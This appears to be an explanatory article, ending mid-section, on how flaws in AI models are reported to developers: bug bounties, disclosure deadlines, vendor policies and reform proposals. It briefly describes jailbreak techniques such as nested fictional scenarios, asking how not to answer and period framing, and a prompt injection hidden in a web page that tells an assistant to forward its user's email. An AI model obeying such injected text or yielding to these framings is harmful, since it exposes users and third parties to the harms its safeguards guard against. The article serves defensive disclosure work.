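# Reporting Flaws in AI Models Back to Their Developers

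## How flaw reporting works in software, and what differs for AI models

Flaw reporting means telling the maker of a system about a fault that someone else has found in it. Software companies and security researchers have spent decades settling whom to tell, how long to wait and when to publish. Developers of AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have borrowed parts of those rules. Many of the people who find faults in their models are outsiders, either companies that build products on a model or researchers who test it on their own initiative. Developers depend on reporting channels to learn of faults that turn up in such products and fix them, but those channels are often missing. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offer no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mention AI-related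 risks.

### The parties and the terms

An AI product usually involves several parties. The model developer trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A cloud host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. A deployer offers a product built on a model, usually someone else's, and users use that product. Developers are called "upstream" and deployers "downstream", though one company can have several of these roles.

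A third-party researcher is a tester who has no contract with the developer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) distinguishes these researchers from the developer's own staff and from testers it hires. A coordinator is a neutral body that passes a report to every affected party and manages the timing of publication. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this for software since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

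Seven terms recur in the debate:

- A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A chatbot that gives dangerous mental-health advice to a sincere user has a flaw, although nobody attacked it.
- A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a gap that lets a stranger take over someone else's session with an AI assistant.
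- An *incident* is a real event in which a flaw has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Someone makes a fake sexual image of a colleague with an image generator and circulates it.
- A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. "Time Bandit", the subject of CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), worked by tying the conversation to a particular period of history.
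- A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable method that defeats the safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain, for example a single block of text that unlocks almost any question about chemical weapons.
- *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads, and that the system then treats as an instruction. A web page might contain a hidden line telling a visiting assistant to forward its user's email.
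- A *transferable flaw* also works on other models, often from other developers. The "Inception" jailbreak of 2025 worked on eight services with almost the same wording.

The definitions of flaw and incident come from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its definition of a flaw is close to the software definition of a vulnerability, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* ties to the violation of a security policy. The AI definition keeps this structure but widens the policy to cover safety and other unwanted effects, so it includes many complaints that a software security team would never see.

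### One software bug, from discovery to patch

The standard practice in software is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC describes it as a process in which the participants keep asking what they should do and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

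An ordinary bug from 2025 in curl, a free tool and code library for moving data across the internet, shows the steps. Many applications contain the library, libcurl, often without advertising it. When a website sets a cookie over an encrypted connection and marks it "secure", a later unencrypted connection to the same host should not be able to overwrite it. According to curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), a mistake in comparing cookie paths in versions 7.31.0 to 8.15.0 made the library read past the end of a block of memory. The program could then crash, or let the unencrypted site replace the secure cookie.

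Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero, found the bug and reported it to curl on August 11, 2025. Under curl's *Reporting vulnerabilities*, such reports start out private and go to a handful of trusted people through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many organisations. One of them acknowledges the report, and the team then investigates and writes back to accept it or explain why it was rejected. This checking and ranking of reports is called triage. The team rated the cookie bug "Low" because an attacker would have needed to control the unencrypted site or intercept the traffic, and could not control the contents of the memory that the library wrongly read.

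The curl team reserved the number CVE-2025-9086 five days after the report, according to OpenCVE's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025). A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number publicly identifies one vulnerability, so that everyone who ships or runs the affected code can refer to the same flaw. On September 5, the team warned a mailing list for makers of Linux distributions, who package curl for their own users. On September 10, thirty days after the report, it released version 8.16.0 with the fix and published its advisory.

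The version of the advisory on the security site Openwall (2025) links to the single code change that fixes the bug, so anyone who did not want the new release could apply that change to an older copy. The maintainers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, did much the same, closing their ticket for the bug (Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9086 curl*, 2025) on September 20 with a repaired build of the older version 8.11.1. The fix went from the upstream project to a downstream one in ten days, and both projects could identify exactly what had changed.

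### Deadlines

Vendors are often slower than the curl team was, so finders and coordinators set deadlines to keep reports from going unanswered. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes details of a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may move the date if attackers are already using the vulnerability, the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or the fix requires changing an established standard. It will also negotiate with vendors.

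Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give people time to install it. A patch on day 47, for example, means publication on day 77. If there is no patch, Project Zero publishes on day 90. A vendor that can finish the patch within 14 more days may get a grace period, which moves publication to day 120. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90. Other finders set different deadlines. The security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days, or 7 under active exploitation, and grants no extensions.

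Willis (2025) later announced a trial in which Project Zero publishes the vendor's name, the affected product and the date the 90 days run out, all within about a week of filing a report. Project Zero continued the practice into 2026. These deadlines have no legal force, but they work because the finder or the coordinator holds the information and has said in advance when it will be released.

### Disclosure programs and bug bounties

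A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel and set of rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. Each has a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaws it covers.

curl has run both. Its curl database entry for the cookie bug shows an award of 505 US dollars. Reporters could at that time claim such sums from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, as daniel.haxx.se's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped the payments. Its explanation, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, was that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The channel itself stayed open. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026), curl's founder Daniel Stenberg reported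 that the flood of submissions had dried up substantially. He was careful about the cause, because the project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same moment, and some of the people sending junk may simply have lost the address. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

The distinction carries over to AI. Professional Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute have suggested principles for both bounty and disclosure programs that deal with bypassed safeguards. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has one of each. They describe a bounty for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers must apply to join, and an unpaid program, open to anyone, for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking.

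### Three ways in which model flaws differ

*A failure may not repeat.* The curl mistake occurs every time the same cookies arrive in the same order, though the damage varies with what is in memory. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it fully on the next. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, built an exploit that took control of sessions in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. It worked about half the time, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

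Rarer failures are harder to confirm, and so are their fixes. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on one try in ten and each try is independent of the last. A reviewer who runs it five times has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing only refusals, and may well close a genuine report. If a developer then tests a fix that did nothing, 20 tries would still all end in refusals 12% of the time, and it takes 29 refusals in a row to push that chance below 5%. Longpre and Appel recommend that a report about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears across the relevant prompts, which a curl report doesn't need to do.

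Developers can't fix a jailbreak by patching a single line of code, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together and nobody can point to the ones that make a given jailbreak work. Safeguards include changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse, and external tools such as classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs (NCSC, quoted in Parsons, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*). A developer can adjust any of these, but each adjustment changes the likely response to a whole range of inputs and may make the model refuse harmless requests. Blocking one wording also leaves similar wordings unblocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques.

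People disagree about how much harder this makes a fix. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across disciplines, and that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The ChatGPT Agent case only partly supports them. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, but CAISI's exploit chained conventional software faults with agent hijacking, and fixing one of the conventional faults may have been enough to stop it.

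A company that runs its own model has one advantage over the curl project. It can change the model for all its users at once, without waiting for a distribution such as Fedora to rebuild anything. That advantage disappears once the weights are public. After the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, *Policy Pulse* (2026) pointed out that disclosure now has to account for modified copies that no one controls.

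*Many products can use the same model, and a single jailbreak may work on several models.* People reach Claude through Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. A company that deploys the model may see a bad output first but have no access to the weights. The developer can change the weights but may not know which version and settings the product was using.

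Software products share components too, such as libcurl, but a single team maintains libcurl, and its patch serves every application that contains the library. When a jailbreak works on rival companies' models, each company has to find its own repair. CERT/CC, a coordinator, tried to apply the software procedure to two such jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The first, "Inception", asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safeguards do not apply. It worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. The second, which asks the model how it should *not* answer, worked on all of these except Meta AI.

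CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published its notice on April 25, which gave the first five companies fifty days and X seventeen. The notice has no entry for Microsoft, although it lists Copilot as an affected service. Of the seven companies with entries, only DeepSeek supplied a statement, calling the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and denying that it was an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had altered their services to stop the jailbreaks, but the entries do not show which vendors did so or what they changed, whereas the equivalent record for the curl bug goes down to the line of code.

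People who work on AI flaw reporting have different views on how it should work. Some developers would pay only for discrete faults that an engineer can reproduce and fix, and would take reports of jailbreaks and objectionable content through other channels. Longpre and colleagues want one shared system that accepts every kind of flaw and passes each report to everyone it affects. Others argue that outside evaluators, not the companies whose models they test, should decide when to publish. Still others think reporting and response should be legally required, because developers can ignore a voluntary program.

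## The case for paying only for discrete, fixable faults

OpenAI opened its first public bug bounty in April 2023, offering $200 for a minor finding and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. The bounty platform Bugcrowd handled reports and payments. The early results looked much like those of any software company. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had identified 14 vulnerabilities within about a day, with an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, though one person had received $6,500.

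People were also trading ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media by then, but OpenAI's bounty paid nothing for them. The rules also exclude getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code, as well as hallucinations, meaning output the model has made up. OpenAI pays for a report about a prompt or response only if the problem also has a security effect that someone can verify directly on a system covered by the bounty.

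OpenAI's stated reason, which TechTarget quoted at the launch, was that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Addressing them often takes substantial research, so OpenAI asked people to report them through a separate form, where its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

### What a bounty has to settle

For every report to a bounty program, somebody has to decide whether to pay and how much. Software faults make these decisions manageable. An engineer can follow the steps in the report and check whether the fault occurs. If two people report the same fault, the first one gets the credit. Severity depends on what an attacker could reach, and the developer closes the report when the fix ships. OpenAI promises credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration.

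A typical jailbreak has almost none of the features of a discrete, fixable fault. If one person gets forbidden instructions out of a model by asking for a bedtime story, and another by asking for a film script, it isn't clear whether they have found one flaw or two. If the company pays for both, someone else will submit another variation, such as a stage play. If it pays only for the first, it turns away inputs that still work. Anyone with an account can produce such variations with almost no effort, and staff would have to read them all. The curl project stopped paying for reports because so many were junk, even though it had none of these complications.

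OpenAI's rule about its Python sandbox shows the kind of evidence it prefers. ChatGPT can run code in a sealed-off environment, and a newcomer might mistake running code there for a break-in. Anyone who claims to have escaped must include the output of a standard command that names the operating system's kernel. If it shows a particular 2016 version, they are still inside, so one command can rule out a mistaken claim. Jailbreaks have no equivalent test, and the two sides can disagree even about whether one has happened. For instance, VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes how Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have bypassed the model's safeguards after its launch in June 2026.

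Google has given two further reasons, which *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) collected along with other companies' policies. The first is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The user who talks a chatbot into breaking its rules sees the result on their own screen, and this exposes no other customer's data. With prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker and the victim are different people. The second is that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", which would leave a bounty program with reports it could never close.

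The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is convincing when the output is a rude joke, but much weaker when it is a method for making a pathogen, because the people at risk are outside the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for some biological jailbreaks, so neither can consider this argument decisive. A developer that can't stop every jailbreak may still gain a lot from stopping the easiest or most dangerous ones, which weakens the argument that jailbreaks aren't worth paying for because they can't be "fully" fixed.

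Other companies give similar reasons. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors that exclude AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact and seven that describe the supposed attack as expected behaviour. Five cite difficulty reproducing the result, among them Meta, which excludes issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Four consider the risk low enough to accept, and two, including OpenAI, say they cannot patch the flaw directly.

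### A report that fits the model

*OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* (Rai, September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account of OpenAI's bounty program working as intended. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, were taking part in the program and using Anthropic's Claude to help them look for faults. They found a vulnerability in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum. The vulnerability gave them authentication tokens, which keep a user logged in, and these also worked on ChatGPT and on GitHub, where OpenAI keeps code.

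The researchers got into one employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. They proved their access by submitting a proposed change to the repository, and did not explore sensitive information. OpenAI then carried out an internal review and fixed the vulnerabilities.

This was clearly a failure, because outsiders should not be able to propose changes to a private repository. Engineers could trace the route from the forum to the code and close it. But the flaw was in ordinary software and in the way accounts connected to each other. Claude was used in the search, and no model's behaviour needed repair. The case is good evidence that bounties find conventional faults at an AI company, but it is little help in judging whether they could work for flaws in a model.

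OpenAI has kept raising its rewards for such finds. In March 2025 it raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, and on November 2, 2026 it announced a larger overhaul. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the midpoint of the pay range for anything rated medium or above has more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT is now up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

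Bonuses multiply the base payment. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature, 1.15 for a high-quality report, and a further bonus for researchers with a long record in the program. OpenAI's top example comes to $171,925, which implies that the long-record bonus is also a factor of 1.15. The same factors raise a $30,000 base to $51,577, the amount Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click. That flaw would have earned $6,500 under the old scale. These sums are worked examples, and OpenAI has not said that it paid them to anyone.

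The quality bonus follows from the argument for discrete faults. OpenAI says that a reliable proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and judge the damage. Paying extra for one shifts some of the triage to the person reporting the bug. Clubic points out that OpenAI does not present the bonus as an answer to the large number of unreliable, often AI-generated reports, though it could plausibly also help with those.

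Typical payments are much smaller than the headline figures. In spring 2026, days after OpenAI's safety program began, DIGIT found that the page for the older security bounty listed 417 rewarded bugs and an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months. Punto Informatico considers the old rewards low compared with those of OpenAI's competitors, and notes that the company Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

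### Paying for model behaviour that repeats

OpenAI has run private bounty campaigns on particular harms, such as biological-risk content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. On March 25, 2026, it launched a public program that pays for some faults in how its models behave. This Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened to the public alongside the security program, accepts abuse and safety risks even when they don't count as security vulnerabilities. Staff from both programs sort the reports and can move one across if it arrived in the wrong place. The scope has three categories:

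- *Agentic risks* concern products that act for a user, such as a browser assistant. They include prompt injection by a third party that hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. They also include an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. The category extends to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.
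- *OpenAI proprietary information* includes model outputs that reveal confidential information related to the model's reasoning, and other leaks of company secrets.
- *Account and platform integrity* covers ways around controls on automated use, manipulation of the signals that mark an account as trustworthy, and evasion of suspensions or bans.

For third-party prompt injection, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check. A reviewer who tries an attack five times, independently, has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed if it works half the time, compared with 41% if it works one time in ten. The US government's exploit against ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would have been right at the threshold.

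The threshold is more useful for confirming a report than for judging how dangerous the flaw is. An attacker who plants text on a web page loses nothing when an attempt fails. If a thousand agents visit the page and one in ten obeys, the attacker has hijacked a hundred agents, yet the flaw still falls below the threshold. A developer might reasonably deal with the reliable attacks first, but a rare failure can do a lot of damage in a product with many users.

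OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues reported with clear recommended steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI sets the amount at its discretion. DIGIT counted two rewarded reports in the program's first days, with an average reward of $500, which is too little data to judge the program by.

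General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are a model using rude language or returning information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws outside the three categories if they open a direct path to user harm and allow "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

This program makes the developers' position easier to defend than it was in 2023. The old rules excluded nearly all model output. Under the new ones, OpenAI pays for reports of some bad model behaviour, provided that a reviewer can reproduce it and there is an identifiable harm. OpenAI is limiting payment to faults its staff can confirm and repair, rather than excluding model behaviour as a category.

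Google, Microsoft and Meta have also written AI-specific rules. Piao and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, Google sent abuse risks to a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program and rated reports by impact and probability. Google also accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or learns how it is built, because a model's architecture and weights are valuable intellectual property. Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI flaws. It defines one type, adversarial perturbation, as an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", so the flaw must repeat every time. Meta lists factors that lower a payout, such as the attack giving only limited internal access.

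### Universal jailbreaks as a test with a pass mark

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks since at least 2024, in a way that addresses several of the objections. Its bounties are for universal jailbreaks, and it writes the harmful questions in advance, so both sides know what counts as success. It also pays for the method, which avoids most of the problem with jailbreaks framed as bedtime stories or film scripts. Participants attack a particular safeguard, which Anthropic can retrain.

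That safeguard is Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes rules about which content to allow and which to block, uses them to generate artificial examples in many languages and styles, and trains the classifiers on these examples to spot suspicious inputs. The Decoder reports that the system wrongly flagged an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic could therefore build a broad defence against jailbreaks and measure its drawbacks, although its researchers acknowledged that it would not stop every universal jailbreak.

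In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its unreleased safeguards. It later published the results of a test of the prototype classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, some 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, about 16 hours each, and none succeeded.

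Anthropic then ran a public demonstration of the system from February 3 to 10, 2025, and this time some participants got past its defenses. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams shared $55,000. One passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another used what HackerOne calls a borderline-universal one, and the other two needed several individual jailbreaks.

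The two tests had different formats and participants, so they can't show whether the system had become weaker or the attackers better. They do show why a developer would want to keep testing. Participants found no universal jailbreak in two months, but one turned up within a week once more people could try. For $55,000, Anthropic learned of four ways through its defences and got a large record of failed attempts, though the payments don't prove that the jailbreaks stopped working afterwards.

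Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed with the original goal. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the ten questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. He has a point, since someone planning an attack may need only one answer. The programs have since moved somewhat in his direction. The public test paid two teams that had no universal method, and both companies' current biological bounties allow smaller rewards.

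After the public test, Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for a bounty on another unreleased system, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a permanent program that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and focuses mainly on detailed information about biological threats. Participants apply through a form, and Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers, for authorised testing only. It scores the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale.

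OpenAI (2026) runs a similar scheme, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. In July 2026 it turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into this permanent private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Entrants have to defeat a set biosafety challenge, though OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

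The limits on entry and publication make sense for material that could help someone build a weapon, but they also restrict who can report a jailbreak for a reward and whom they can tell about it. A developer at a company that builds on Claude might find a universal jailbreak during ordinary work, and would have to apply and be accepted before submitting it for a reward. Once in the program, participants may not disclose any jailbreak outside it without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix. If the same method works on a rival's model, they need that consent before they can warn the rival.

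Anthropic has started paying for reports of conventional faults too. In May 2026, it closed its unpaid disclosure program on HackerOne to new submissions and directed reporters to a paid bounty program instead (Anthropic, 2026).

### What 264 vendors accept

Most companies that sell AI products have nothing this elaborate. Piao and colleagues combined nine AI-related product lists from Gartner, a market research firm, and merged duplicates to get a sample of 264 companies, from developers of large models to makers of code assistants and data science tools. For each company, they looked for a reporting policy in the standard security file on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines, and then checked the company's own site.

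No reporting channel was found for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% an unpaid disclosure program, while 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws, though 48% of model developers did. Just 8% of model developers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

The researchers then recorded which types of flaw each of the 48 policies accepts or excludes. To check the coding, two of them independently labelled 100 passages and agreed closely. The table gives the counts for eight types. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from.

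| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Bypassed authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer out of another's data, but they disagree about flaws in what the model says. This pattern fits the developers' argument well.

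These percentages are based on few policies. The 27% for jailbreaks is three policies out of eleven, and it would rise to 36% if one more of those companies accepted them. For hallucination, one more acceptance would double the rate. The percentages also exclude companies that don't address the subject. Of all 264 vendors, about 1% expressly accept jailbreaks and 3% expressly exclude them.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because these companies say how they want people to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaw types to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, direct AI issues to a separate channel without rewards. OpenAI's entry is out of date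 because the study predates the Safety Bug Bounty.

The largest group is the 115 vendors whose policies do not mention AI, though this does not always mean they refuse reports of AI flaws. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, yet the company had patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. In 49 cases the company used an outside bounty platform whose submission form offered AI categories, but had not said whether it would accept reports in those categories.

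The other 103 vendors are labeled "restrictive", but only seven of them explicitly refuse reports about AI. The remaining 96 have no reporting channel, even for ordinary software bugs.

Of the 33 bounties in the study with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less, perhaps because the flaws seemed less serious or easier to find. No bounty offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaws.

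### The harms that bounties leave out

The main objection to the developers' position is that much of the harm people report concerns what models produce. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. They linked 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 to vendors in their sample. Content problems made up 41% of these incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems as vulnerabilities.

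OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions and 26% of those in misinformation incidents, yet its bounty excludes misinformation. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), which made up less than 10% of the incidents.

These figures don't reliably measure what bounties should cover. The database relies on media reports, and the media are more likely to cover a chatbot's false claim than a leak that a company has quietly fixed. Bounties are also meant to find faults before anyone gets hurt, so a successful one should reduce the number of recorded security incidents. More than half of the incidents date from before 2023, when few people used chatbots, so many must involve other kinds of AI system. Even with a generous allowance for all this, the gap between 41% and 5% is large, and vendors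 say openly that they exclude such problems.

The developers reply that people can still report flaws that a bounty excludes. OpenAI has a form for feedback on model behaviour. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) also kept jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses out of the CVE numbering system and encouraged people to use "dedicated channels". Dropbox, Cohere, Canva and GitHub likewise direct AI issues to an alternative channel. The reply is partly reasonable, since a user who gets a racist answer from a chatbot needs an easy way to tell the company and probably doesn't expect to be paid.

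But OpenAI makes different promises for the two routes. Under its bounty rules, it undertakes to respond promptly, fix confirmed vulnerabilities in a timely manner and credit the first reporter, and it aims to allow publication within 90 days. For reports about the model, testers get legal protection under the same rules, and OpenAI's researchers can use the reports to improve the model. OpenAI doesn't commit to fixing the problems in these reports or to answering by a set time. In some very limited cases it may reward academic research on model safety, which people have to submit as a paper to a separate email address.

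Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors use dedicated safety channels and monitoring to track content problems over time, and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not ask vendors to pay for reports of these problems.

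## The case for one shared system that takes every kind of flaw

Many bounties exclude reports that a model gives biased or dangerous answers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a formal procedure for such findings, modelled on the one for software bugs. It would include a standard report, a review by the vendor, a right of appeal and a public catalogue of recognised flaws.

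One of their opening examples is The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper alleged that ChatGPT was trained on its articles without permission, and offered evidence that the chatbot reproduced text from them word for word. The Times had the money and audience to make people pay attention, which a freelance writer with the same complaint would probably have lacked.

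The existing system for reporting software vulnerabilities can't simply take on these complaints, because the CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that ranks women lower than equally qualified men may harm none of the three. When Cattell and colleagues wrote their paper, MITRE, which manages the CVE system, recognised only two CVEs for machine learning systems. They therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Longpre and colleagues later adopted a broader test, the violation of any stated or implied policy.

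### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Everyone expects a machine learning model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report about one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only require more training examples. A report describing an easy way to get any message past the filter is much more useful. Some outputs are so bad that a developer can't accept even one. But for many complaints about bias, a single example proves little, so the reporter needs a fair sample.

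Reporters and developers can both misuse samples. Someone who wants to show that a chatbot is politically slanted could run 500 prompts and submit only the 20 worst answers. A developer could reject an honest report by claiming that its own data, which nobody else can see, shows no problem.

Cattell and colleagues would require each vendor to publish an extended model card, a document that describes the whole system, so that both sides have something to check against. The card would state what the system is for, with numbers where possible. One example is a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for any customer with more than 100 devices. The card would also list known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix in the next year, and these would be out of scope.

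A reporter would submit the inputs and outputs and argue that they contradict the model card. The vendor would check whether the evidence supports the claim, and then whether the behaviour falls within scope and violates the stated intent. If the vendor rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine the vendor's confidential data without releasing it, and could recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. A test event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 later tried out model cards, statistical reports and such a panel.

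After accepting a report, the developer would keep its examples and rerun them periodically, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next. This partly answers OpenAI's argument that safety problems are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly. A developer can track the failure rate of such a problem from version to version without having to declare it closed. But the tests cover only the examples someone has submitted, and a developer could train a model to pass them while similar prompts still fail.

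A bigger weakness is that the vendor writes the card, so if a company promises little, few problems will count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues found the card for a model from the French developer Mistral too sparse for their process. Their remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it. If thousands of companies used a general model to answer medical questions, people could report bad medical answers even if the card never mentioned medicine. They leave the threshold open, and vendors would at first identify the common uses themselves, so a reluctant vendor could still delay.

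### Reports that reach the whole supply chain

The 2024 proposal is mainly about a dispute between one reporter and one vendor. In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors published a broader call for reform that also covered flaws affecting many companies. The co-authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, argued that developers' own testers can't cover everything. He estimated that about a billion people were using AI systems in dozens of languages, and doubted that the internal teams had a fluent speaker of each. He said that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet because they don't know where to report it, email a single company, or post it on social media so that nobody else announces it first. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025),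 he added that neither an email nor a public post ensures a fix.

Longpre and Appel set out three main remedies in their summary of the paper. The first is a standard flaw report, which identifies the system, the time, the behaviour, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Reports of bad outputs also include how often they occur. Tags help recipients decide which reports to handle first. If every company receives the same fields, it is also easier to tell when reports about different models describe the same flaw.

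Second, every developer would run a disclosure program that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Reporters should be able to stay anonymous and still talk to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw, so an email address would not be enough. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules.

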